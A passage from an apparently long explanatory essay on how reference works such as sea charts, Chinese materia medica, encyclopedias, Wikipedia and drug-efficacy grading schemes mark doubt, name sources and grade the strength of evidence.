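IHO adopted the new definition of ED. According to IHO's *NCWG4 Meeting Minutes* (2019), the Netherlands endorsed the proposal and the group agreed to draft an amendment. The agreed text appears in IHO's *Report of the Nautical Cartography Working group (NCWG)* (2020) and in the March 2021 edition of the standard. The entry on Rep changed little, so a chartmaker has to infer from the definition of ED that new reports belong under Rep.

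IHO's *Standards and Specifications* lists a newer edition, from March 2026, as current, but the definition has probably not changed. The response form in IHO's *Amendments to S-4 from NCWG10* (2024) lists no change to the rules on doubtful dangers, and the member states' comments on the new edition, printed in IHO (2026), don't mention those rules.

A new definition does not correct existing charts. Someone who finds ED on an older chart cannot tell whether the chartmaker disbelieved in the rock or was only waiting for confirmation. The IHO has had the same trouble with its two symbols for sunken wrecks of unknown depth, one for dangerous wrecks and one for the rest. Offices often used to choose between them by estimating whether the wreck was deeper than a certain limit, such as 20 or 28 metres. The limit varied between countries and changed over time as ships came to need deeper water.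 The IHO standard says that one symbol may therefore have different meanings on the same chart, and that the user may not know this. It says offices should reassess every such wreck, or at least explain the inconsistency in their national key.

### Dictionaries and remedy books

Dictionary editors mark doubt in ordinary words. The entry for "dog" gives the spelling, pronunciation and meaning without qualification, but in the etymology an editor may write "origin uncertain" or "origin unknown". Scholars can trace the word to Old English *docga* but have not convincingly explained where that came from. The phrase limits the doubt to one part of the entry, as "SD" (sounding doubtful) limits it to one depth on a nautical chart. It also shows that the editor considered the question, which a blank space would not.

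Readers can understand "origin uncertain" without a key, but the phrase is vague, as "doubtful" was. It could mean that scholars have proposed several origins and cannot choose between them, or that nobody has proposed a good one. Editors can avoid this by using "uncertain" only for disputed origins and "unknown" for those with no good explanation, or by printing the rival explanations with a "perhaps".

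Early modern remedy books often mark the entries that have supposedly passed a test, as van Deventer's circle does, rather than the doubtful ones. These books were collections of medical recipes, some printed and many handwritten for use at home. A compiler might end a recipe with the Latin phrase *probatum est*, "it has been tried".

*Probatum est* is a much weaker mark than the circle, because van Deventer was vouching for surveys behind his own map. The phrase does not identify who tried the remedy, on whom or how often. Someone who copied a recipe from a neighbour's book could copy the phrase too, and the next reader could not tell whether the new book's owner had ever tried the remedy. If a compiler ended nearly every recipe with the phrase out of custom, it would no longer distinguish the good ones from the others.

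Even an honest trial of a remedy might prove little. Most people recover from a cold, so a cold remedy will seem to work for most people who take it. Chartmakers are stricter about what counts as a test. Heeley considered a reported wreck unconfirmed until a trusted survey had found it, even if the ship that reported it was reliable.

### Taking the mark off

A doubt mark is supposed to be temporary, so someone has to decide what evidence is enough to remove it. Under the chart standard, when a survey ship or some other conclusive means has disproved a danger in the open ocean, the office must remove it from the chart. The office must also announce the removal and the reason for it in a Notice to Mariners, the bulletin that navigators use to correct their charts. If a survey finds the danger, the office must publish its position, depth and extent. The standard also repeats a 1947 recommendation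 that offices review the warnings on their charts and remove any that do not seem to refer to an actual or possible danger.

The marks are partly meant to bring in evidence. The 2014 paper explains that Rep and ED encourage ships to send in whatever they find that makes a danger more or less likely. One sighting is enough to put a rock on the chart, but a ship that sees nothing may have passed a few hundred metres to one side of it. Removing a rock usually takes a proper survey, which is expensive, so offices are likely to add marks faster than they remove them. In his 2013 comments, Heeley estimated that hundreds, if not thousands, of charted objects other than shoals were marked as reported.

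Electronic charts should make the backlog easier to manage. An office can store doubt about a rock as a value in the rock's record, with different codes for unsurveyed and unconfirmed positions. In principle, it could then list every doubtful object in a region before sending out a survey ship. With paper charts, someone would have to search for the abbreviations by eye.

The IHO also advises in its standard that undiscovered islands in deep water are increasingly unlikely, and that satellite images and other modern data may allow offices to remove doubtful features with confidence. Heeley did not think images were enough for every kind of danger. He wrote that he would not remove a doubtful rock or submerged post in a muddy river from the chart until someone had gone to investigate.

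## Naming the source and printing the disagreement

The abbreviation Rep on a sea chart shows that someone has reported a rock, but not who reported it. A navigator who knew that the report came from a careless captain could give it less weight. A source mark is a sign, colour, name or citation that shows where one statement came from. Unlike a doubt mark, it doesn't show whether the compiler believes the statement, so a compiler can attach one to any statement and leave readers to judge the statement by its source.

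### Tao Hongjing's inks

Tao Hongjing, who gave disused drugs a class of their own around the year 500, also used ink and script size to show where each part of his materia medica came from. He used red for the text of the *Divine Farmer's Classic*, an anonymous work about five centuries old that described 365 drugs. He used black for what he added from the records of later physicians, which included another 365 drugs and remarks on those already in the classic. He put his own comments in smaller script. Mayanagi (2005), in *The three juan edition of Bencao jizhu and excavated sources*, explains the scheme from Tao's preface and a surviving fragment.

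The ink can change in the middle of an entry, so a reader might see that one use of a drug comes from the classic, the next from a physician, and the description of the plant from Tao. This takes up hardly any room, whereas Ortelius's lists of towns he could not place filled whole corners of his maps.

It also doesn't let a reader tell apart the many physicians covered by black. Some readers may have taken red as a sign of truth when it only showed that the text was old, because tradition credited the classic to Shennong, a legendary ruler who tasted herbs to learn what they did.

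### Copies with and without the colours

Anyone who copied the book by hand had to switch between two inks at the right words. So did anyone who copied the *Newly Revised Materia Medica*, a revision of Tao's work that the Tang government issued in the same style in 659. The surviving copies of the two works differ in how much of the scheme they keep.

| Copy | Contents | Source marks |
|---|---|---|
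| Turfan fragment, probably seventh century | Four of Tao's drug entries | Red, black and small script |
| Dunhuang scroll, 718 | Tao's preface only | No red |
| Pelliot 3714, from Dunhuang | Part of the Tang revision | Red and black |
| Stein 4534, from Dunhuang | Part of the Tang revision | No red |
| Ninnaji copy, Kyoto | Part of the Tang revision | No red |
| Pelliot 3822, from Dunhuang, late eighth century or later | Eight vegetables from the Tang revision | One colour and one size of script |

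The scroll of 718 has no drug entries for the inks to divide, so it is weak evidence that scribes neglected the colours. Stein 4534 and the Ninnaji copy are better evidence. Their scribes either left out the red or copied from manuscripts that had already lost it.

Pelliot 3822, which lost the most text, is a paper leaflet about 8 centimetres wide, with a hole for binding it to others. Liu (2021), in *Healing with Poisons*, thinks that a local healer, probably a Buddhist monk, used it in his practice. The copyist gave scallions the whole front of the leaflet but shortened several entries on the back, including those for plants that grew far from Dunhuang. Some of the missing words come from the classic itself, which is not cut in any other surviving manuscript of the work.

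The copyist made more than twenty errors, but dropping the colours was probably not one of them. A healer who wanted to know what scallions were good for may not have cared which dynasty the advice came from. Losing the colours would matter only when two pieces of advice conflicted or when someone copied the leaflet.

Modern reproduction caused the same loss. The Japanese scholar Kuroda Genji photographed the Turfan fragment in Berlin in 1933 and reported that it had red and black writing, but his photographs were in black and white. Mayanagi found them too poor to confirm his description. The fragment had ended up in East Berlin after the war, and Mayanagi obtained a colour copy only in 1993.

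Printers replaced the red with white characters on a black background. In the *Zhenglei bencao*, a large materia medica of the Song dynasty, text from the classic appears this way, and the physicians' records appear in ordinary black characters. A woodblock cutter could make the white characters without a second ink by carving out the character instead of the wood around it. The method is older than that book, since the preface to a government materia medica of 974 explains it.

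Printers could still get the colours wrong. *A Bibliographical Study on Bonchogyeongjipju(本草經集注)* (Kim, Baik and colleagues, 2010) reports that two editions of a later version print the entries for musk, deer antler and gentian entirely in black. Someone with only one of those editions would conclude that the classic did not mention musk. Faded ink or an entry with no colours would at least make a reader suspicious, but an entry wrongly printed in black looks the same as a correct one.

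Kim and colleagues also write that all surviving copies of the Tang revision have lost the marks, but Mayanagi reports that Pelliot 3714 kept them. Mayanagi is more convincing here because he names that manuscript and two others that lost them.

The marks later helped scholars reconstruct lost texts, a use that Tao may not have planned. The *Divine Farmer's Classic* no longer survives as a separate book, and people today read reconstructions made by Chinese and Japanese scholars since the seventeenth century. Tao's book is also lost, apart from the preface and fragments. When the Chinese scholar Shang Zhijun reconstructed it in 1994, he relied on the white and black characters of the *Zhenglei bencao* to decide which words had been red. Where editions disagreed, he had to compare them with other works. If every printer had set the text in one style, separating the classic from what later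 physicians added would have been much harder.

### Correcting an author without erasing him

The officials who revised Tao's work in 659 endorsed his notes on 138 drugs and corrected him on 404, according to Liu. Yet they copied his notes in full even where they thought he was wrong, and added their own at the end of the entry after the words "carefully examined".

One of these corrections concerned gelsemium, a very poisonous plant. Tao had written that the young plant looked very much like *huangjing*, a herb taken to prolong life. The officials replied that the two were nothing alike, since *huangjing* grows upright and gelsemium spreads along the ground with leaves like a willow's. They added that gelsemium grew only in the far south, which Tao had probably never visited. They also said they had searched the north-west for a second kind he mentioned and found none.

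The revised entry gives both descriptions, with their sources, and shows why the officials preferred their own. This is better than silently replacing Tao's note, because many readers already owned his book or had learned from it and would otherwise have faced an unexplained contradiction between the two books.

But a claim can also survive for centuries because it has a respected name attached. Tao wrote that cormorants lay no eggs and spit their young out of their mouths, and that pregnant women were therefore afraid to eat them. An eighth-century author recommended that a woman in labour hold a cormorant to make the birth easier. Kou Zongshi, a minor official who finished his own materia medica in 1116, noticed that these accounts conflicted. He had once worked in an office that backed onto a large tree with thirty or forty cormorant nests. He watched the birds mate and found greenish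 eggshells all over the ground.

Kou complained that nobody had ever questioned the story, though Tao had written it down about six hundred years earlier. In another example from *Good Formulas* (Chen, 2023), Kou criticised Tao's account of a gigantic stonecrop in the south. Tao had introduced the account with "it was said", and Kou took this to mean that Tao had never seen the plant.

These cases support the objection that naming a source doesn't show that anyone checked the claim. Readers could see that the cormorant story came from Tao, but not whether he had looked at a nest. But Kou could object to the stonecrop claim so quickly because Tao had admitted that he was repeating hearsay. A more exact attribution makes it easier to see what still needs checking. "Tao says, from what people told him" is more useful than "Tao says", and would also have helped readers of the cormorant entry.

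Adding notes without removing any also makes a reference work harder to use. By 1249 the successors to Tao's book described 1,746 substances, with centuries of quotations under many of them. Paul Unschuld's introduction to *The Ben Cao Gang Mu* describes how compilers added new material without commenting on contradictions or earlier mistakes, and says that this left readers "abandoned". Someone who wanted to know how to prepare a drug had to read all the notes and quotations on it and then decide whom to believe.

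Li Shizhen reorganised this material in the *Ben cao gang mu*, a materia medica of 1593. He divided entries by subject, so that all the quotations about preparing a drug stood together. Where he needed them, he added a heading for uncertain issues and another for correcting errors. Earlier authors, for example, had called gypsum by several names and used some of those names for other minerals. Li collected the relevant quotations and then gave his own conclusion. When he could not explain a name, he said so.

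Li listed more than 868 titles as sources, but Unschuld points out that he took many quotations second- or third-hand from later encyclopedias. Some quotations may therefore be credited to books Li never opened. If an encyclopedia had miscopied a dose, Li's reader would have blamed the original author.

### Labels in Vincent of Beauvais and the Encyclopédie

Vincent of Beauvais, a Dominican friar in thirteenth-century France, compiled the *Speculum maius* ("Great Mirror"), an encyclopedia of several million words made up largely of extracts from other books. He labelled the extracts with their authors' names. Earlier Bible commentaries often had such names in the margin, but Vincent explained in his prologue that he had put them in the body of the text because scribes easily moved marginal names to the wrong place. Scribes could also copy his labels with a single ink, whereas Tao's method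 required red as well.

Vincent marked his own remarks and what he had learned from recent teachers with a separate label. He knew that his authorities contradicted one another, for instance on whether air is naturally hot or cold. He described his job as excerpting, not writing a treatise, so he reported what each author had said and left readers to choose.

That division of labour is defensible for questions Vincent could not test, such as the nature of air, but less so for contradictions he could have settled by looking something up. He also warned in the prologue that some of his extracts from Aristotle, which other friars had made, did not always keep Aristotle's wording or order. The label over such an extract still gave only Aristotle's name, so anyone who opened the book in the middle would not know that a friar had rearranged the words.

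The *Encyclopédie* of Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert, which began to appear in Paris in 1751, identified most of its contributors by a letter in brackets at the end of their articles. D'Alembert's was O, and Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who wrote on music, had S. The key to the letters was in the first volume. Louis de Jaucourt, who wrote roughly a quarter of the articles, signed with the initials D.J.

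These letters helped readers in a different way from Vincent's labels. If an article on music was bad, readers knew to blame Rousseau and could be wary of his other articles. But the letter did not show where the contributor got the information. The project had started as a translation of Ephraim Chambers's English *Cyclopaedia*, and contributors borrowed heavily from Chambers and other reference works. A contributor's letter could therefore appear under a paragraph someone else had written decades earlier.

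Diderot's own articles were harder to identify. The first volume explained that an asterisk at the beginning of an article meant he had supplied it as editor, and that an article with no mark was his as an author. This worked only as long as everyone else signed. Over the years other people's unsigned articles went in too, some by contributors who had good reason to hide their names, because the royal council withdrew the work's licence in 1759. A printer's mistake could also leave off a contributor's letter. Scholars still disagree about which of the unsigned articles Diderot wrote.

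### Four Ophirs, five Californias

Mapmakers could name their sources as Vincent did. On his map of ancient Spain, Ortelius added a note off the coast that the Cassiterides islands were "here according to Ptolemy". He drew no islands there because he thought the Cassiterides lay near England. From the note, a reader who knew Ptolemy's *Geography* could see that Ortelius had left the islands out on purpose.

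A small inset on Ortelius's map of biblical geography shows four possible sites for the port of Ophir and names the authority for each. The sites are in the Caribbean, western South America, southern Africa and southern Asia. Van Duzer says Ortelius preferred southern Africa. A note beside the inset refers readers to Ortelius's geographical dictionary for his views.

This arrangement suits a question that ships' captains did not need to settle. The inset shows how far apart the candidates are, and a scholar can see from the names whose arguments to read. Ortelius also gives his own opinion, but readers have to look in another book for his reasons.

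A list of sources for a whole map is much less useful than a source named for each part. The German mapmaker Martin Waldseemüller listed his sources at great length on a sea chart of the world in 1516, with little explanation of how he chose between them. Such a list shows that the mapmaker had read widely, but a reader who doubts one coast can't tell which source it came from.

In the eighteenth century some mapmakers went further and printed whole rival maps together. Didier Robert de Vaugondy's 1770 sheet on California has five, copied from originals of 1604, 1656, 1700, 1705 and 1767. One shows California as an island. The five maps share a few place names, such as Mendocino and Cabo San Lucas, but little else. The title lists the five sources without indicating which to trust.

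Robert de Vaugondy made the sheet for the *Supplément* to the *Encyclopédie*, to illustrate articles on geography by Samuel Engel. Van Duzer sees it as a surrender to uncertainty, which fits the sheet on its own, but Engel's article took a position. It praised the Jesuit Eusebio Kino's 1705 map, which showed California joined to the mainland, but argued that Kino had not travelled far enough to know about the rivers coming from the west, so the older maps "must regain their rights". Robert de Vaugondy also published the maps separately, and people who bought only the maps saw the disagreement without Engel's argument.

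Readers who see five maps listed in a row may also count them as votes, which can mislead because mapmakers copy one another. Suppose four charts show the reef off Ostrey one mile out and a fifth shows it three miles out, that these are the only two possibilities, and that a chartmaker working independently is right two times in three. If all five worked independently, the odds are 8 to 1 that the reef is one mile out. If three of the four matching charts were copied from the fourth, only two of the five are independent, and the odds are even. To weigh rival versions properly, readers need to know who copied whom, and a list of dates and names is only a start.

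Alexander Dalrymple, the hydrographer who complained about contradictory materials, used the same method for sailors. In 1789 he published a sheet comparing five charts of India's Malabar coast between Mangalore and Bombay. They include a French chart of 1745, an English one of 1703 and an old manuscript. He wrote that he engraved conflicting charts "when I had nothing to enable me to decide on the merits of either".

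Dalrymple printed only the disagreements he had tried and failed to resolve, and a sailor aboard ship was unlikely to do better. This answers much of the objection that a compiler who only lists versions leaves the work to the reader. The alternative was to merge the charts, which can be worse than choosing the wrong one. A merged chart would put the Ostrey reef two miles out, where neither original chart has it.

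A captain can use a sheet like Dalrymple's even though the charts on it disagree. With both positions of the reef in front of him, he can keep more than three miles from each and be safe whichever chart is right. Van Duzer thinks that printing such a sheet amounts to declaring a map of the region impossible until more information arrives, which is too strong for a captain's purposes. Because he can't steer for two places at once, the captain would have more trouble if the charts disagreed about the entrance to a harbour.

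Dalrymple's sources are also uneven. One of the five is a Dutch chart with no date or maker's name, and Van Duzer notes that it is hard to trace. A sailor can learn almost nothing from the label "Dutch" about how far to trust the chart.

A compiler can print a disagreement about measurements as well as about coasts. Vincenzo Coronelli's 1687 map of the eastern Atlantic and the Indian Ocean has two sets of lines of longitude, one based on traditional estimates and the other on new astronomical observations by French Jesuits. A note in the corner mentions the two systems, and a navigator can read a port's position in either. Coronelli did not use the new values in his later maps of the Indian Ocean, so the double grid may show how unsure he was.

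### Wikipedia's rules and tags

Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that anyone can edit, relies on published sources rather than its contributors' names, since many contributors use pseudonyms. Under its verifiability policy, readers must be able to check any statement against a reliable published source. Editors must give an inline citation, usually a numbered note directly after the text it supports, for quotations and for anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. The editor who wants to keep a statement must find the source for it.

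The policy does not ask editors to establish that a statement is true. A related rule forbids them to publish their own research. Kou could not have corrected Wikipedia's article on cormorants by describing the eggshells behind his office unless he had first published his observations elsewhere. This rule excludes some good evidence, but other editors could not have confirmed what Kou saw, or even that he was an official and that the tree existed.

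An editor who finds an unsupported statement can delete it, find a source or add the tag "citation needed". The tag appears straight after the doubtful words and normally carries the month it was added. An old tag on a popular page is therefore a reason to doubt the statement, much as an old "Rep" (reported) on a chart is a reason to doubt a rock in busy waters. Hundreds of thousands of articles in English Wikipedia have these tags. For contentious claims about living people, where a false statement can do serious harm, editors must remove unsourced material at once instead of tagging it.

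Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors should name who holds each view in a dispute and give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. An article on Ophir should not give four proposed sites equal space if nearly all scholars favour one. This spares readers some of the work that Robert de Vaugondy left to the buyers of his maps, without letting editors decide the question themselves. Prominence is only a rough guide to truth, though. In Kou's day, the false story that cormorants spit out their young had the more prominent source.

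Many statements on Wikipedia still lack a citation. In *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023) estimated that the share of sentences in the English edition missing a needed citation had fallen by 20 percentage points in a decade. They found that more than half of the statements that needed a source now had one, and that fewer than 1% of references pointed to sources the community considers unreliable.

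A reliable source may still not support the sentence that cites it. Wikipedia has a separate tag for this, "failed verification", which covers a case that Vincent's and Li's labels did not. An editor can add it only after reading the source and not finding the claim there. *Improving Wikipedia verifiability with AI* (Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that looks for weak citations and suggests replacements. Among the 10% of citations that the system rated least likely to support their claims, people preferred its suggestion to the existing source 70% of the time.

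Few readers look at the sources. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, recorded a month of visits to English Wikipedia. Readers clicked on a reference in about one of every 300 page views (0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on phones). They clicked on references more often in short and low-quality articles, which suggests that many were looking for information the article lacked rather than checking what it said.

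These figures weaken the idea that citations let each reader judge for themselves, but only one careful reader has to find a mistake for everyone else to benefit. At that click rate, an article with 30,000 views a month and 50 references would get about 100 clicks on them, an average of two each. A reader who found a mistake this way could correct the article or tag the sentence the same day, whereas Kou had to write a book.

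## Grading the strength of the evidence

Citations and other source marks leave readers to judge how far to trust each source, which few readers do. With an evidence grade, the compiler does part of this work by rating the strength of the support for a statement on a fixed scale, according to a stated rule. Compilers usually put doubt marks only on the entries that worry them. A grading scheme covers the sound entries too, so readers don't have to guess what a missing mark means.

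### The Drug Efficacy Study

Between 1966 and 1969, the US Drug Efficacy Study graded the claims for more than 3,400 drugs. Since 1938, companies had needed to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, but they did not generally have to show that it worked. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines, sometimes required proof that a drug worked if it was for a deadly disease that doctors could already treat, because an ineffective drug would be unsafe in that case, according to the agency's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

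Congress changed the law in October 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. The new law required companies to provide substantial evidence, from adequate and well-controlled studies, that a drug worked. A controlled study compares patients on the drug with similar patients who receive a dummy pill or another treatment. The FDA official Robert Temple called the new standard "a revolutionary requirement" (quoted in Meadows, 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*).

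The law also required the FDA to evaluate the drugs it had approved on safety alone since 1938, according to the agency's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*. That was too much work for its own staff, so it hired the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, an article on reforming the FDA, reports that 180 specialist physicians and researchers served on the Academy's 30 panels.

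The FDA's order, reprinted in the National Academy of Sciences' *Federal Register Announcement of 9 July, 1966*, gave the companies 60 days to send in their labels, a list of about five to ten key publications and any unpublished data. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Organized Collections*, a guide to its archives, the panels also used papers that their own members brought in and the FDA's files. The panels judged each claim separately, so a drug could be rated effective for hay fever and only possibly effective for colds. An FDA regulation lists the six ratings.

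| Rating | What it meant |
|---|---|
| Effective | The evidence supported the claim |
| Probably effective | The claim was likely to be right, but the company needed more evidence or a narrower claim |
| Possibly effective | There was little evidence, though more might turn up |
| Ineffective | No acceptable evidence supported the claim |
| Ineffective as a fixed combination | There was no good reason to think that each ingredient added to the effect of the mixture |
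| Effective but | The drug worked, but the panel had a reservation, for instance because a safer drug existed |

"Ineffective" covered drugs that nobody had properly tested as well as drugs that had failed a test. "Effective but" was based more on a comparison with other drugs than on the strength of the evidence.

A rating could also depend on how a panel voted. William Barclay, who sat on one of the panels, recalled that if all but one member found a drug effective, the panel would compromise on "probably effective". A doctor could not tell from the phrase whether the evidence was middling or one panel member had disagreed about good evidence.

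According to the FDA, the panels found only 12% of the drugs effective for all their claims and rated 40% of the claims below "effective". Some of the low ratings threatened very popular products. Mintz (1969) reported that the study had called Panalba, one of Upjohn's best-known drugs, hazardous. When the FDA moved to take Panalba off the market, Upjohn sued in its home town, Kalamazoo. The company lost on appeal, and sales stopped in 1970.

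### The box on the label

The FDA published the panels' reports in the Federal Register, the government's daily bulletin of rules and notices, which few doctors read. The agency acknowledged that the conclusions were slow to reach prescribers. In the early 1970s it began requiring a boxed statement in the package insert of any prescription drug whose maker still advertised a doubtful use.

The box on the label listed the drug's uses under "Effective", "'Probably' effective" and "'Possibly' effective". It ended with a note that the uses with weaker evidence needed further investigation before they could be given a final classification. The type had to be at least as large and prominent as the type on the rest of the label. In advertisements, an asterisk beside a weakly supported claim pointed to its rating in a note at the bottom of the page.

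The FDA justified the box without having to prove any drug useless. It reasoned that a rating below "effective" showed "a material weight of opinion among qualified experts" against the company's claim, so a label that omitted the rating was misleading and the company was guilty of misbranding.

Companies could avoid the box by dropping the claim. A doctor who had prescribed the drug for that use for years would have found a shorter label with no explanation, much as buyers of d'Anville's map of Africa could not tell what he had removed. The FDA anticipated this and could require the company to disclose the reason if the change was large enough to mislead prescribers.

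Because each use had its own grade, a doctor could keep prescribing a drug for the uses that worked. But the box gave no reasons for the grades, so a doctor had to look up the panel's report to learn whether "possibly effective" meant one small trial or several contradictory ones.

### What became of "probably" and "possibly"

The FDA intended the middle grades to be temporary. A company usually had a year to produce better evidence for a "probably effective" claim and six months for a "possibly effective" one. If the company did not, the FDA moved to withdraw approval. The final verdict was either effective or lacking substantial evidence of effectiveness.

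Some companies went to court. The Fourth Circuit's *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972) concerns Lutrexin, a drug for menstrual pain and threatened miscarriage. The study had rated it "possibly effective" but found the supporting documents inadequate. In 1973 the Supreme Court upheld the demand for well-controlled studies but ruled that Hynson had submitted enough to deserve a hearing.

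FDA's *A Brief History of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research* gives the results for 3,443 products as of 1984. The agency had found 2,225 (65%) effective and 1,051 (31%) not effective, and 167 (5%) were still pending. A product counted as effective if it worked for at least one of its uses, so the 2,225 would include any product that had lost four of its five claims.

A few cases lasted much longer. The FDA lets a drug stay on sale while its case is open, so a company with a weak drug has little reason to hurry. *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (Karst, 2016) reprints a reply to Congress in which the FDA counted fewer than a dozen open cases, covering about 20 active ingredients. The FDA now lists five, including one on extended-release nitroglycerin and one on amphetamines. It issued its most recent final decision, on tablets that combine oestrogen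 and androgen, in May 2026, almost sixty years after the order to the companies.

A similar review of non-prescription drugs, which began in 1972, also had a middle category for ingredients that were probably safe and effective but needed more testing. The FDA eventually decided to take these ingredients off the market until there was enough proof, like those the panels had rejected.

### Whether good drugs were lost

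The historian Edward Shorter argues that the review eliminated useful drugs, especially for anxiety and depression. *Before Prozac* (2009), a review of his book of the same name, summarises his claim that doctors abandoned promising older drugs too early and replaced them with less effective ones. Shorter blames the FDA more than the drug companies.

The psychiatry panel considered 68 drugs, and the FDA later withdrew 33 of them. Sixteen of the 33 were mixtures, which had to meet the extra requirement that each ingredient help. Shorter has a stronger case on the "antineurotics", drugs for everyday anxiety and low mood, because 13 of the 18 disappeared. The panel's members worked mostly in universities and mental hospitals, while family doctors and internists wrote most of the prescriptions. Well-controlled trials of psychiatric drugs had started only around 1955, so few of the drugs had been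 through a good one. Shorter adds that the panels did not know how the FDA would use their ratings. A rating of "possibly effective" ended up removing a drug from the market if its maker would not pay for a large new trial.

The panel rejected the antineurotic captodiame mainly because of a single trial in 17 restless elderly patients. A trial that small can easily miss a real effect. Suppose each patient has a 70% chance of doing better on a drug than on a dummy pill, and investigators accept the drug only if at least 13 of the 17 do better, roughly the usual standard for ruling out luck. The drug would fail the trial about 61% of the time.

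But the favourable evidence was often no better. In a trial of another antineurotic, emylcamate, 72% of the patients with neuroses had a good or excellent response, against 64% on an older drug, meprobamate. The investigators stopped using the placebo after fifty patients and did not tabulate its results, because patients quickly recognised it. Since anxiety often passes untreated, nobody can tell without those results how many of the 72% the drug helped.

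The case for the review is that useless drugs harm patients, who pay for them, risk their side effects and may go without something that works. Steven Galson, who ran the FDA's drug centre when Meadows was writing, said that many drugs on the market before 1962 did not work for the uses on their labels. Eleven of the 13 antipsychotics that the psychiatry panel considered stayed on the market, as did both of the tricyclic antidepressants, so the panel was not hostile to psychiatric drugs in general.

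Shorter argues convincingly that the FDA treated unproven drugs as if they had failed, but he is less convincing that the withdrawn drugs worked. The withdrawals also made it harder to find out, since few companies will pay to test a drug they cannot sell. Leaving "possibly effective" on the label indefinitely would have kept these drugs available but removed most of the pressure on companies to run a trial.

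### GRADE

In its final verdict, the FDA decided both how good the evidence was and whether doctors could use the drug. Later medical scales separate these judgments. The most widely used is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which an international group of researchers began to develop in 2000. Reviewers use it to rate all the evidence on how a treatment affects one outcome, such as pain or death.

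GRADE has four levels. "High" means the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. "Moderate" means it is probably close but could be substantially different, "low" means it may well be substantially different, and "very low" means it probably is.

Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, start at high. Observational studies, in which patients and doctors choose the treatment and researchers record what happens, start at low. Reviewers then move the grade down for any of five problems:

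- flaws in the studies that could bias the results
- results that disagree with one another
- patients or treatments that differ from the ones in question
- too little data for a precise estimate
- signs that unfavourable studies never appeared in print.

Graders can raise the rating of the evidence if the effect is very large, if larger doses go with larger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

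Suppose three randomised trials of a migraine drug agree, but they had only 90 patients between them, and the patients knew whether they were taking the drug. Reviewers might lower the grade from "high" to "low", taking off one level for bias and one for imprecision. Observational studies of hip replacement for severe arthritis, by contrast, show such large improvements in pain and walking that reviewers can raise the grade.

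Two reviewers can still disagree over whether a flaw should lower the rating by one level or two. But they are supposed to write down the reason for every step, so a reader can see where they disagree, which was not possible with Barclay's compromises.

Guideline writers grade their advice separately from the evidence, as strong or weak. Strong advice normally needs good evidence, but there are exceptions. If a patient on the blood thinner warfarin starts bleeding into the brain, doctors should reverse the drug's effect at once, even if the direct evidence for doing so is poor, because waiting could be fatal. Under GRADE, the evidence for emylcamate might have been rated low or very low, and guideline writers could still have suggested it for patients whom nothing else had helped.

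### An official "we don't know"

The US Preventive Services Task Force is a panel of outside experts that advises American doctors on screening and other preventive care. It gives an A or B to services it recommends, a C to services that doctors should offer only to selected patients because the overall benefit is small, and a D to services it advises against. It issues an I statement, for "insufficient", when it cannot weigh the benefits against the harms because studies are missing, poor or contradictory.

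In the Task Force's 1996 guide, C meant that there was insufficient evidence to recommend for or against a service. A doctor who saw that C could not tell a service that nobody had studied well from one that people were unsure about recommending. In 2001 the Task Force introduced a separate letter, I, for insufficient evidence, and kept C for services whose benefits and harms it could estimate and had found closely balanced.

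In 2023 the Task Force issued an I statement on whether doctors should examine the skin of adults without symptoms for signs of cancer. Such a statement is honest but gives little help to a doctor who has to decide what to do for a patient, so the Task Force adds what it does know, such as how much illness the service might prevent, what harm it might do, what it costs and how many doctors already offer it. It also advises that patients who receive the service should understand the uncertainty.

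An I can still have the same practical effect as a D. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires most private insurers to cover services graded A or B at no charge to the patient, but not services with an I. A patient may therefore have to pay for a service whether the experts found it useless or could not reach a conclusion.

### Two symbols in the British National Formulary

The British National Formulary, a regularly updated drug book used by prescribers across Britain, has two marks that a reader could easily mistake for evidence grades.

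An upside-down black triangle marks a medicine under additional monitoring by the regulator, usually because it is new. The regulator asks doctors to report every suspected side effect of these medicines, but mainly serious ones for most established drugs. The triangle is useful because trials are too small to find rare side effects. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including at least one case.

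The other symbol marks preparations that the book's editorial committee considers less suitable for prescribing. They are not usually the first choice, although a doctor may have good reason to use one. The evidence that such a drug works may be excellent, as with drugs rated "effective but" in the Drug Efficacy Study.

Neither symbol shows how strong the evidence is that a drug works. A new drug with a triangle may have been tested in much larger trials than a sixty-year-old drug without one.

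### Zones of confidence

Sea charts grade areas instead of single statements. The hydrographic office that makes an electronic chart divides it into zones of confidence, according to how accurate the positions and depths are and how much of the seabed the surveyors searched. Navigators see each zone's grade as a pattern of stars. Admiralty (2023), the British chart publisher, explains that the best zones have six stars and the worst have two rather than one, because a single star could look like the symbol for a rock.

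| Zone | Possible error in position | Possible error in depth | Depth error at 10 m | Search of the seabed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 m + 5% of depth | 0.5 m + 1% of depth | 0.6 m | Complete |
| A2 | 20 m | 1 m + 2% of depth | 1.2 m | Complete |
| B | 50 m | 1 m + 2% of depth | 1.2 m | Incomplete; uncharted dangers are unlikely but possible |
| C | 500 m | 2 m + 5% of depth | 2.5 m | Incomplete; some depths may be badly wrong |
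| D | Worse than C | Worse than C | More than 2.5 m | Incomplete; large errors in depth may occur |
| U | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

Suppose a ship's keel is 8.5 metres below the waterline, and its captain wants to cross a spot with a charted depth of 10 metres. Ignoring the tide, there should be 1.5 metres of water under the keel. In zone A1 the possible error is 0.5 metres plus 1% of the depth, or 0.6 metres, so there should still be at least 0.9 metres under the keel. In zone C the possible error is 2 metres plus 5% of the depth, or 2.5 metres, so the real depth could be as little as 7.5 metres. That would be a metre too shallow, and the ship would run aground.

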